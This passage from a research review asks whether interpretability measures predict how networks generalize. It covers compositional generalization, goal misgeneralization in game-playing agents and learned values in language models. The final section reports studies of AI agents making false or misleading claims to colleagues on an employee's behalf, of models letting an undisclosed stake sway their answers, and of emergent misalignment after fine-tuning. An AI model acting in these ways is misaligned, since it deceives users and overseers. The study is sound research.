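| Up to 10% | Poorly, below 80% accuracy | No | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | Yes, at 100% accuracy | Increasingly | 60 to 80% |
| Above 75% | Yes | Strongly, explaining over 80% of the variation | Above 90% on most datasets |

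Probe accuracy doesn't distinguish the last two rows, but additivity does. An additive code is therefore a better sign of generalization than the mere presence of information about colour and shape.

However, the researchers measured additivity on pictures of all the combinations, including the unseen ones, so this was not a forecast. An additive code that covers the blue circle nearly guarantees the right answer, so we should expect additivity and accuracy to go together. The researchers also chose which version of each network to keep by its accuracy on the unseen combinations. The networks with more additive codes had more varied training data, so the comparison can't show whether additivity would predict which of two networks with the same training data does better.

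Additivity could be used to predict generalization if researchers measured it only on training combinations, but they would need enough combinations to test it. Any activations for a red square, a red circle and a blue square fit a sum exactly, because the vectors for the two colours and two shapes can be adjusted to match them. A test needs combinations that constrain one another, such as all four pairings of two colours with two shapes. With ten colours and ten shapes, a set of up to 19 combinations may contain no such constraint, but any larger set must contain at least one. Even then, a network could have an additive code for familiar combinations and encode unseen ones in the wrong place, as the encoders tested by Montero and colleagues did.

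Uselis and colleagues came closer to forecasting generalization, using large pretrained networks. They estimated a vector for each property value from only two combinations containing that value, then used these vectors to classify pictures of the other combinations. Accuracy was above 90% for some properties and much lower for others. CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, did best on colours, while DINOv2, trained on pictures alone, did best on shapes and related properties. A network can therefore have an additive code for one pair of properties but not for another.

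Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, studied tasks that share components. When networks generalized to new combinations of components, a linear probe could read the components from their activations. The same measure correlated with image generators' failures to combine familiar concepts. Likewise, in the table above, every network that did well on unseen combinations had readable properties, although readable properties didn't guarantee high accuracy. Redhardt and colleagues also found that more data and larger models led to generalization, which is compatible with the work on images if the additional data contain new combinations and not just more examples of the old ones.

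### Homomorphism error

An and Du turned the definition of a compositional code into a number. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations, so if a network's representations are homomorphic, combining the representations of "jump" and "twice" should give the representation of "jump twice". The *homomorphism error* measures the departure from this ideal:

error = average of |*r*(whole) − *g*(*r*(parts))|²,

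where *r* stands for "the representation of" and *g* is a small function fitted to the network's activations. The error is zero if *g* computes every whole exactly from its parts.

They trained small Transformers on a language like SCAN and inserted between 0 and 15 nonsense words into the training commands, with five networks at each of the 16 levels. As the number of nonsense words rose, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and average accuracy on clean test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve relating average error to average accuracy across the levels had an *R*² of 0.73.

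A second experiment made low homomorphism error part of the training goal. The networks trained this way had lower errors and higher accuracy than networks with the same random seed and noise level. The accuracy difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.023).

The weakest point is what counts as the representation of the whole. An and Du define it as the average of the activations at the words it contains:

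*r*(jump twice) = ½*r*(jump) + ½*r*(twice).

Under this definition, the whole is always a simple function of its parts. In the training experiment, *g* received both vectors on the right, so it only had to learn to average them. A function that does this exists even for a network that has memorized every command. The error must therefore depend on other things, such as how easily a small function can fit the averages. It also depends on the size of the activations, since halving them all would divide the squared error by four without changing their structure.

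The *R*² of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks because it describes a curve fitted to 16 averages that span only about five percentage points of accuracy. The nonsense words probably affected both the error and the accuracy. Counting them would also have predicted the decline, with no need to look inside the networks. When the researchers instead varied the number of layers from one to ten, neither the error nor the accuracy changed much.

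The training experiment is better evidence because it compared networks with the same noise, but the extra goal may have helped by changing something other than compositional structure. In both experiments, the training commands contained at most two action words and the test commands contained 5 to 12. The tests therefore measured productivity more than systematic generalization. The measure has the advantage of using only training commands, so researchers could calculate it for a new network before testing it.

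### Languages that networks invent

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) makes a larger comparison, using pairs of networks that develop a code. A sender network receives an object with two to four properties and produces a string of symbols, from which a receiver network must recover the properties. The researchers train the two networks together and hold out a random tenth of the possible objects.

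They measured how compositional the messages were on the training objects alone. One measure, *positional disentanglement*, gives each position in the message the score

(information about its best-matching property − information about the next best) / total information in the position,

and averages the scores over all positions. If the first symbol always gives the colour and the second always gives the shape, the average is 1. Suppose instead that the first symbol gives the colour, but the second is *a* for red squares and blue circles and *b* for red circles and blue squares. The second symbol alone says nothing about either property, so its score is 0 and the average is 0.5. Yet the receiver can still work out the shape from both symbols together, and the code follows a simple rule.

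The researchers compared this measure and two others with accuracy on held-out objects in 141 settings, usually with ten pairs of networks in each. Only four settings had a significant correlation (*p* < 0.01) for any of the three measures, about as many as chance alone would produce across so many tests. However, ten pairs are enough to detect only a strong correlation. Among the most accurate languages in one setting, positional scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, so high accuracy did not require a high score.

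Still, of the languages with a positional score above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on held-out objects. For topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages, the figure was only 11%. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that positional structure is sufficient for generalization but not necessary. But the 90% figure combines languages from all the settings, and the number of possible objects also strongly predicted accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.86), so some of the high-scoring languages may have generalized because their training objects were varied.

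Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, replied that random held-out objects make the test too easy. They used objects with two properties, each with 100 possible values, and let the value 0 appear in only three training objects, much as "jump" appeared in few contexts in SCAN. The original networks failed on almost all held-out objects with a 0. Networks designed to do well on SCAN got an average of 42% right over 20 runs. Every successful language had a high score for positional structure or topographic similarity, but many languages with fairly high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina therefore reached the opposite conclusion, that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient.

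But they calculated these scores on the held-out objects, so the scores didn't predict generalization in advance. In most of the errors, the networks got the other value right but replaced the 0 with the same wrong value, whatever that other value was. The networks had evidently learned to treat the two properties independently but had learned one value incorrectly. A compositional code can't produce the right answer when one of its parts is wrong, so this mistake affected every combination containing that value.

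Whether compositional messages help also depends on the task. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, constructed tasks where non-compositional languages did as well as compositional ones or better. Auersperger and Pecina explain that if the correct output is an arbitrary scrambling of the inputs, messages scrambled in the same way look unstructured, but the receiver only has to copy them. We shouldn't expect a measure based on colour and shape to predict success on a task whose answers don't depend on colour and shape in a regular way.

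Synonyms cause a further problem for such measures. If a language uses two symbols for "red" at random, each position contains more information in total but no more about colour, so the positional score falls even though the language still combines colours with shapes by a general rule. Conklin (2025) argues in a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* that compositionality reliably emerges in neural networks alongside this sort of variation.

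### When structure and behaviour come apart

Vegner and colleagues explain such disagreements with the linguistic distinction between competence, the knowledge a speaker has, and performance, what the speaker does with it. They distinguish three cases:

- *The network passes a test that doesn't require systematic representations.* Success then reveals nothing about the inside. Some animals, for example, solved a task that seemed to require the concepts "same" and "different" by responding to how varied the items were.
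- *The network passes a test that does require them.* On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, it must have systematic representations. Researchers would still have to look inside to confirm this, and finding none would be a major theoretical result.
- *The network fails a test that requires them.* It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them.

The survey describes an example of the last case, in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a Transformer on tasks constructed from hidden variables. A probe could recover those variables from the network's activations, but the network still failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only when the researchers added another network that received the variables directly as input.

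Something similar may happen in language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 models from four families. One task was to judge whether adding an adjective preserves an implication. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested. The models also had to judge whether a small elephant is a small animal and whether a turncoat is a kind of coat.

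Tests of the models' activations gave results consistently above chance, but the models' scores varied widely. On the first task, Llama-2-7B scored 78 out of 100 before being fine-tuned to follow instructions and 18 afterwards, while the evidence from the activations changed much less. Knowing that a model encoded the relevant information therefore helped little in predicting its score.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between what the models represent and what they can do. On two of the three tasks, the researchers trained probes on correct answers, whereas the models had to answer from a prompt. On the elephant task, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if the two answers were equally common. Those models may have had trouble with the format of the questions. Dhar and colleagues ran no causal interventions,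 and nobody knows which phrases were in the models' training data, so we can't use the study to judge how they handle held-out combinations in particular.

A network can also succeed without the expected structure. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) gave networks a grid with one coloured object and an instruction, such as "move left". Training included only four of the eight possible combinations of two shapes, two colours and two instructions. Three standard architectures and one designed to represent objects separately failed completely on the combination furthest from training. A network the researchers designed to copy whole rows and columns got it right every time.

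The last layer of this network shows which input pixel each output pixel came from. A program that recognized the object would move only the object's pixels. The network moved the object correctly but also moved much of the background, and its error for background pixels was about half that of a random shuffle. The final picture was still correct because the background pixels were all black. When instructed to rotate the object, the same architecture failed on held-out combinations.

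Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that high accuracy on held-out combinations is not enough to establish compositional features. Their network clearly lacked a separate representation of the object, but its method still had structure. It shifted rows and columns, which works for any shape and colour, so it could combine an instruction with whatever was on the grid. The task required only this more limited rule, which makes it an example of the first case in the list. Researchers who had checked for a representation of the object would have wrongly predicted that the network would fail on the held-out combinations.

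### Predicting which rule a network will use

The clearest case of prediction comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The accepted strings, such as "(())", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while the rejected strings had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking how they nest. The researchers excluded from training all strings on which the two rules disagree, such as "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

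Every network was at least 99% accurate on ordinary test strings. On the new kind of string, most networks clearly followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A small group accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket, but did not use this shortcut on familiar strings.

To predict which rule a network would apply, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, the components that determine how much information a Transformer takes from each position. A string breaks the nesting rule wherever more brackets have closed than opened so far. Some heads consistently gave these positions more or less weight than other positions. The researchers identified such heads using only familiar strings, and found that networks with at least one of them usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. This was true for two-layer and three-layer networks separately. Adding attention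 patterns to the training settings improved predictions, and attention patterns also predicted the behaviour of networks that the researchers had not used to fit the predictor.

A second experiment used 79 networks trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because the two were the same word in every training sentence. Some networks had an attention head that gave substantial weight to the main-clause auxiliary in familiar sentences, and these networks tended to follow the main-clause rule when the two rules gave different questions.

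The heads that predicted a rule didn't always help the network apply it. The researchers disabled the attention patterns in the bracket networks by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. In networks whose heads always gave more weight to violations, this made the nesting rule less accurate on the new strings. In networks with a more common type of head, which gave more weight to violations only when the whole string ended in one, it made the nesting rule more accurate. These heads were a sign that the network had learned about nesting, even though they interfered with its use of the rule. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

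Causal tests on familiar inputs would also have been a poor guide to behavior on new inputs. Disabling attention in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A causal intervention can show how a network handles the inputs in the experiment, but the network's parts may play different roles on other inputs.

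### What the better predictors have in common

The comparisons differ most in the inputs used to measure structure, which determine whether the measure could have served as a forecast.

| Work | Structure measured | Inputs used to measure it | Networks compared | Available before the held-out test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | Success of colour and shape edits | Some pairs unseen in training | 6 | Not entirely |
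| Uselis and colleagues | Additivity of the code | All combinations | Image networks with varying training data | No |
| An and Du | Homomorphism error | Training commands | 80, at 16 noise levels | Yes, but they fitted the curve afterwards |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | Structure of messages | Training objects | Usually 10 pairs in each of 141 settings | Yes |
| Auersperger and Pecina | Structure of messages | Held-out objects | 40 pairs | No |
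| Dhar and colleagues | Information in activations | Questions from the same tasks | 12 language models | Unclear, since the training data are unknown |
| Dimitriadis and Samothrakis | Movement of object and background | Familiar and held-out combinations | 2 architectures, 10 runs each | No |
| Li and colleagues | Attention to nesting or main clauses | Familiar inputs | 270 and 79 | Yes, and it predicted left-out networks |

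Familiar inputs are enough to make a forecast, but the forecast can be inaccurate, as the invented languages show. The attention measure probably worked better because it concerned the point on which the two candidate rules disagree. A network that counts brackets doesn't need to track where the nesting fails, so a head that tracks this is evidence against the counting rule. By contrast, a network needs information about colour and shape whether it composes them or memorizes each pair, so finding this information with a probe doesn't distinguish between the two.

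The bracket networks were trained on the same kind of data and differed mainly in architecture, training settings and random starting points, so the measure had to distinguish networks that could not be told apart by their training data alone. In the work on additivity and homomorphism error, the training data changed along with the structure.

Even a good measure may track generalization on only one kind of test. Vegner and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which the same methods ranked differently on different tests of compositional generalization. No single ranking of those methods by internal structure could therefore match all the tests.

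The success with brackets also depended on having many similar networks whose behaviour on the new strings was known, which let the researchers learn that a certain attention pattern usually accompanies the nesting rule. Someone with a single large model and no comparable networks would have to reason from how the pattern produces the behaviour. For the heads that interfered with the nesting rule, purely causal reasoning would have led to the wrong prediction. The correlation might also fail in networks with a different architecture or training, and it is hard to know when to expect that without understanding why the pattern and the rule occur together.

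## Learned goals in reinforcement-learning agents

The bracket networks had learned one of two rules that agreed on every training string, and only new strings showed which one. Agents trained by reinforcement learning raise the same problem about goals. Such an agent is a network that receives an observation, often a picture, and outputs an action. Training reinforces the actions that lead to reward. If two goals would earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue outside training.

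*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers intended. "Goal" describes behaviour here: the agent acts as though it were maximizing a certain reward, whatever happens inside it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations and a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. The first is that it is optimizing some reward *R*, which gives the path the probability

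*p*(path) = sum over all *R* of *p*(path given *R*) × prior(*R*).

The second explanation is that the agent follows fixed responses and has no goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but its path is more probable under the first explanation than under the second. When this test was applied in a small grid, an agent that walked straight to the place where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is too slow for large environments, so researchers have to judge from the behaviour itself there.

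### Two goals with the same reward

Langosco and colleagues built four games in which training left the goal ambiguous.

| Game | In training | At test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | The coin is always at the right-hand end. | The coin is somewhere else. | They usually ignored it and ran to the end. |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner. | The cheese is anywhere. | They went to the corner. |
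| Maze with a coloured target | The target is a yellow line. | The maze contains a yellow gem and a red line. | They chose the gem 89% of the time (102 cases). |
| Keys and chests | Only opening chests earns reward, each chest uses up a key, and chests outnumber keys two to one. | Keys outnumber chests two to one. | They collected all the keys before opening the last chests. |

In the third game, neither goal is wrong, because nothing in training made colour matter more than shape. In the other games, the designers clearly intended one of the two goals.

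A program generated the levels at random, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorizing routes. But this variety did not separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if the two goals lead to different behaviour in it. Most levels with ten keys and three chests are distinguishing, because an agent that values keys for their own sake makes long detours to collect them, but most levels with three keys and ten chests are not.

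A few training levels that separate the intended goal from a correlated one can be enough to change which goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably at test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Agents in the maze needed more variation. When the researchers varied the size of the corner region where the cheese could appear from 1 to 16, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

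### A value estimate that pointed to the wrong goal

The CoinRun agents' goals seem easy to infer. Each agent had an *actor*, which chose actions, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. From these estimates, an observer could have correctly inferred that the agent would neglect the coin.

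When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An observer relying on that estimate would have expected the agent to stop there, but it passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. The actor does not use the critic's estimate when it chooses an action, so the two can diverge and nothing in training corrects the difference.

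### Channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal in the actor itself. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and towards the top right corner in others.

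To find out what affected whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner, the researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the routes to the two diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when the prediction used the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese as each distance grew.

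The third distance, the straight-line distance, is odd because an agent that has to walk through corridors should respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing nearby cheese triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is thin, since accuracy was still 81.7% without the straight-line distance. In twelve similar networks trained with other cheese regions, the estimated effect of straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. Leaving out the distance from cheese to corner lowered accuracy much more, to 75.9%.

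The researchers examined a layer of 128 *channels* about halfway through the network. A channel is a grid of units, here 16 by 16, that apply the same weights to different regions of the picture. By eye, the researchers identified 11 channels whose activity peaks where the cheese is, then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

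When the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value, the agent often headed for the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the spot was from the route to the top right corner. They measured success by averaging the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

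They also recorded the layer's activations for a maze with and without cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar vector for the corner, adding it drew the agent to the corner and subtracting it had no effect. The cheese vector seems to encode where the cheese is rather than how strongly the agent is drawn to it, since adding it didn't strengthen the pull. In most mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

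### What the channels would have predicted

Two goals fit the training mazes: "go to the cheese wherever it is" and "go to the corner, then find the cheese". Both require the cheese's position, because the cheese could be on any free square of the corner region. An observer who found these channels before anyone moved the cheese therefore couldn't have used them to tell which goal the agent had learned, even though the channels have a clear label and a causal effect.

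Channels that track cheese would be more informative in a network trained with the cheese always on the corner square. Such a network could earn full reward without representing cheese, so finding these channels would be evidence against a pure corner goal. Mini and colleagues note that the networks trained with the two smallest regions, of one and two squares a side, did not pursue cheese outside the top right of the maze. Comparing the channels in these networks with those in the others would test whether the channels predict that a network will pursue cheese there.

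The five-by-five network would have supported a weaker conclusion, that moving the cheese should change the agent's route at least sometimes, because the channels affect its actions. That conclusion would have been correct, and the CoinRun agents show that it isn't trivial. But the observer could not have predicted how often the route would change, because that depends on how later layers weigh the cheese against the corner. The forecasts that were right 82.4% of the time were based on the agent's behaviour in new mazes, not on its internals. The researchers also found the channels by moving the cheese, so even the evidence about the channels did not come from familiar inputs alone.

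*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent's decisions more directly, using probes to find representations of its plans in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Edits to the representation of the agent's own route succeeded in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34% for edits based on random probes. Edits to the representation of a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81%. An observer who can read such a plan can predict the agent's next moves in a given puzzle, but the plan is less help in predicting which of two goals the agent would plan for in a new kind of puzzle.

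### Forecasts from the training history

The best forecasts of learned goals so far don't use information from inside the network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then trained on a second object, and some had a distractor present. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

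Their model gives each object a value that is a sum over its features,

value = *φ* · *Sw*,

where *φ* lists the object's features, *w* is ten numbers that change as the model simulates training, and *S* is a matrix shared by all the agents. *S* determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The greater an object's value, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

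The fitted matrix predicts that if an agent starts from zero and trains on a red cross, a blue cross should have 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring 25%. If it trains on a red diamond, a blue diamond should have 42% of the red diamond's value and a red ring 47%. Shape should therefore matter more than colour for crosses and slightly less for diamonds, and the real agents showed the same contrast. Across all features, shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Which feature an agent follows evidently depends on the particular colours and shapes.

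When near-ties were excluded, the model correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 87.7% of pairs. This accuracy was measured on the data used to fit the model, but the model's error was barely higher on held-out training histories. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3% of pairs. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, and if the two target objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's other feature much less.

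The formula resembles Lippl and Stachenfeld's additive models, and the agents' preferences are close to additive but not exactly so. When Brown and Young fitted the best possible sum to each agent's choices separately, its error was 0.125, against 0.092 for a model that fitted a separate value to every object. Terms for pairs of features, such as "red and cross", also improved predictions, reducing the error from 0.177 to 0.161 in a model without effects of one feature on another. The main model, which included those effects but not the pair terms, had a lower error of 0.151.

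These forecasts require the training histories of many similar agents. These agents all had the same architecture, trained in the same kind of maze, and had one random start each, so the fitted matrix probably wouldn't apply to a different kind of agent.

### An algebra of tasks

Composition can be designed into an agent instead of being left to training. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) describes agents for which AND, OR and NOT provably work on new combinations of goals. The proof assumes that all tasks share the same places, actions and rules of movement, and that each action has a fixed result. It also assumes that tasks differ only in the reward for ending at each goal, and that this reward has only two possible values, one for wanted goals and one for unwanted goals.

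An ordinary value function estimates the total reward an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agents in this work learn a *goal-indexed* value function *Q*(*s*, *g*, *a*), with a separate estimate for every goal *g*. During training, a large penalty for ending at any goal other than *g* keeps the estimates separate. The operations on tasks *A* and *B* are then

*A* OR *B*: max(*Q*_A, *Q*_B)

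*A* AND *B*: min(*Q*_A, *Q*_B)

NOT *A*: *Q*_all + *Q*_none − *Q*_A,

where *Q*_all belongs to the task in which every goal is wanted and *Q*_none to the task in which none is. To act, the agent finds the goal and action with the highest value.

In this example, the task is "blue and not square" and there are four objects. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, a wanted object adds 2, and an unwanted one subtracts another 0.1. The table shows the value of heading straight for each object.

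| | Blue square | Blue circle | Beige square | Purple circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps away | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All wanted | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| None wanted | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Blue | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Square | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Not square | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Blue and not square | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

For the blue circle, "not square" is 1.5 − 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.5. The last row is the smaller of "blue" and "not square" in each column. Its highest value belongs to the blue circle, so the agent goes there, although the blue square is nearest. The agent couldn't make this choice with ordinary value functions, because they keep only the best value for each task. That value is 1.8 for both "blue" and "square". In both cases it comes from the blue square and contains no information about the blue circle.

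Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares, in a video game with six kinds of object. Without further training, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, those that were both, or those that were exactly one of the two. Two tasks allow 16 logical combinations, and *K* tasks allow 2^(2^*K*).

The guarantee comes from the operations and the form of the values, not from a unit for "blue and not square". Anyone can check in advance whether a set of tasks meets the assumptions. The guarantee covers new tasks but not new objects. The agent must have learned how to reach a blue circle before it can combine anything. If training never included one, the table would have no column for it, and the theorem would not help.

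In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove that the "all wanted" and "none wanted" values are enough to build every other task. Each entry in the last four rows of the table is a copy of one of those two values, so composing tasks amounts to listing the wanted goals. For example, the goals for "blue and not square" are the set of blue objects with the squares removed. In their experiments, training on more tasks did not improve final performance.

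They also show how much the guarantee depends on actions having fixed results. Suppose a slippery path ends at the blue circle half the time and at the purple circle the other half. The path may be the best route to "any circle" but a poor route to "blue circle", so knowing the best route to each object separately isn't enough. In the worst case, every set of wanted goals requires a different action. The 2020 paper had reported that its method stayed close to optimal when movement was random. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the agent slip more often in a maze with 16 goals, both methods fell short of the optimum, and the original one got worse faster. They suspect the cause is negation, which adds up the errors of three learned value functions. In the video game, the two methods did equally well.

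A person or a language model still has to write the formula. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model learns to translate "pick up a red object that is not a ball" into *red* AND NOT *ball*, and the agent then combines its learned goals according to that formula.

### Commands that exclude a target

Most instruction-following agents have no such algebra and learn what "not" means from examples. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a simulated 3D room from pictures and short commands. It generalized well with ordinary verbs. After learning to find every object but lift only some of them, it could lift the others almost perfectly. It also succeeded more than 90% of the time at putting objects on a bed or tray when it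 had previously only lifted them.

Negation was harder. The room contained two objects, and a command such as "find a not box" meant going to the one that wasn't a box. The agent learned to find every object, but its training included negated commands for only some of them. The test used negated commands for the rest.

| Words negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on other words |
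|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six words, the agent scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it went more often to the object that the command excluded. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other five training objects. With 100 words, learning a separate list of objects for each negated word becomes harder, and a general rule may be easier. The agent's viewpoint also mattered. In a putting task with fewer objects, accuracy on new combinations was 40% in a flat grid seen from above, 60% when the view was centred on the agent, and 63% in the 3D room.

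Modern robots run much larger models pretrained on text and images, yet they have similar trouble. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports that leading models follow familiar instructions almost perfectly but fail when the instructions change slightly. In a pilot, a real robot succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on training instructions and 6 of 40 on new instructions about the same objects, though the two sets of tasks were not matched for difficulty.

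*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot models on negated commands such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The models had learned the tasks from affirmative commands only.

| Model | Affirmative commands | Negated commands | Negated commands, after training on negated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71% | 1% | 69% |
| π0 | 68% | 15% | 71% |
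| π0.5 | 93% | 3% | 89% |

The robots' failures are close to goal misgeneralization because they had the skills to obey but often competently handled the object that the command excluded. When another model rewrote each command in affirmative form, π0.5 rose only to 56%.

The researchers also found an easier remedy than collecting new demonstrations. They added small layers that shift the internal representation of a negated command towards that of a permitted one, such as "place the hamburger on the plate". π0.5 reached 88% with the rest of the model unchanged, and its success on a physical robot rose from 12% to 89%. But the method adapts a model to a given list of negated commands, so these scores, unlike the test with held-out words in the 3D room, don't measure whether the robot would respect an exclusion that wasn't on the list.

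When Li, Sun and colleagues trained the new layers to revise only the model's representation of the command, without also aligning its representation of the image, the success rate on negated commands was just 21%. When they blocked the image representation from receiving information from the text, the model's actions no longer distinguished permitted objects from excluded ones. In this model, the words guide the arm mainly by changing how the model represents the scene, so a probe that found "not the chips" correctly encoded in the text representation could still be a poor guide to what the robot will pick up.

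## Learned values in language models

A robot can fail to follow an exclusion even when someone has stated it. Developers want language models to follow stated instructions and also to behave well when nobody has told them what matters, which requires something like values. Here, a *value* is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. The word describes behaviour, as "goal" did for the game-playing agents.

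*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a glowing five-star review of a cousin's new café but has never been there. To respond honestly, a model has to understand that the review would mislead readers, represent honesty as relevant to the request, and act on it by declining or writing something true. Asking the model about the review can test its understanding, and a probe can test whether it represents honesty. Neither test shows how the model will act, because later layers may not use the representation the probe finds, or the model's tendency to do what the user asked may outweigh its influence.

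Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, observed this gap in a simulated company where AI agents decide which projects their employees join. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different projects, and one of them has to work with Bob. Both avoid him because of past harassment, which they have mentioned only in private messages. Their agents can read these messages, and another agent keeps asking the two agents for reasons.

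Of 140 agents built on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other project, and another 66 misled their colleagues by offering true statements in place of the real reason. Twenty of the 41 acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false before making it. Eighteen of those 20 then found reasons to dismiss the doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. In a test with 100 agents, an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf made almost no difference. An observer who correctly concluded that these agents understood the facts and had considered honesty could still have wrongly predicted an honest answer.

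Values can also affect answers without appearing in the reasoning. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models estimate a lower chance of an AI bubble bursting when the user mentions an investment in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user mentions one in OpenAI. The models don't acknowledge this influence in their answers or written reasoning.

### From insecure code to a toxic persona

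In some cases, internal features have nevertheless been good predictors of how behaviour spreads. The best-known case began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also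 caused it, though a reward contains much less information than a written answer.

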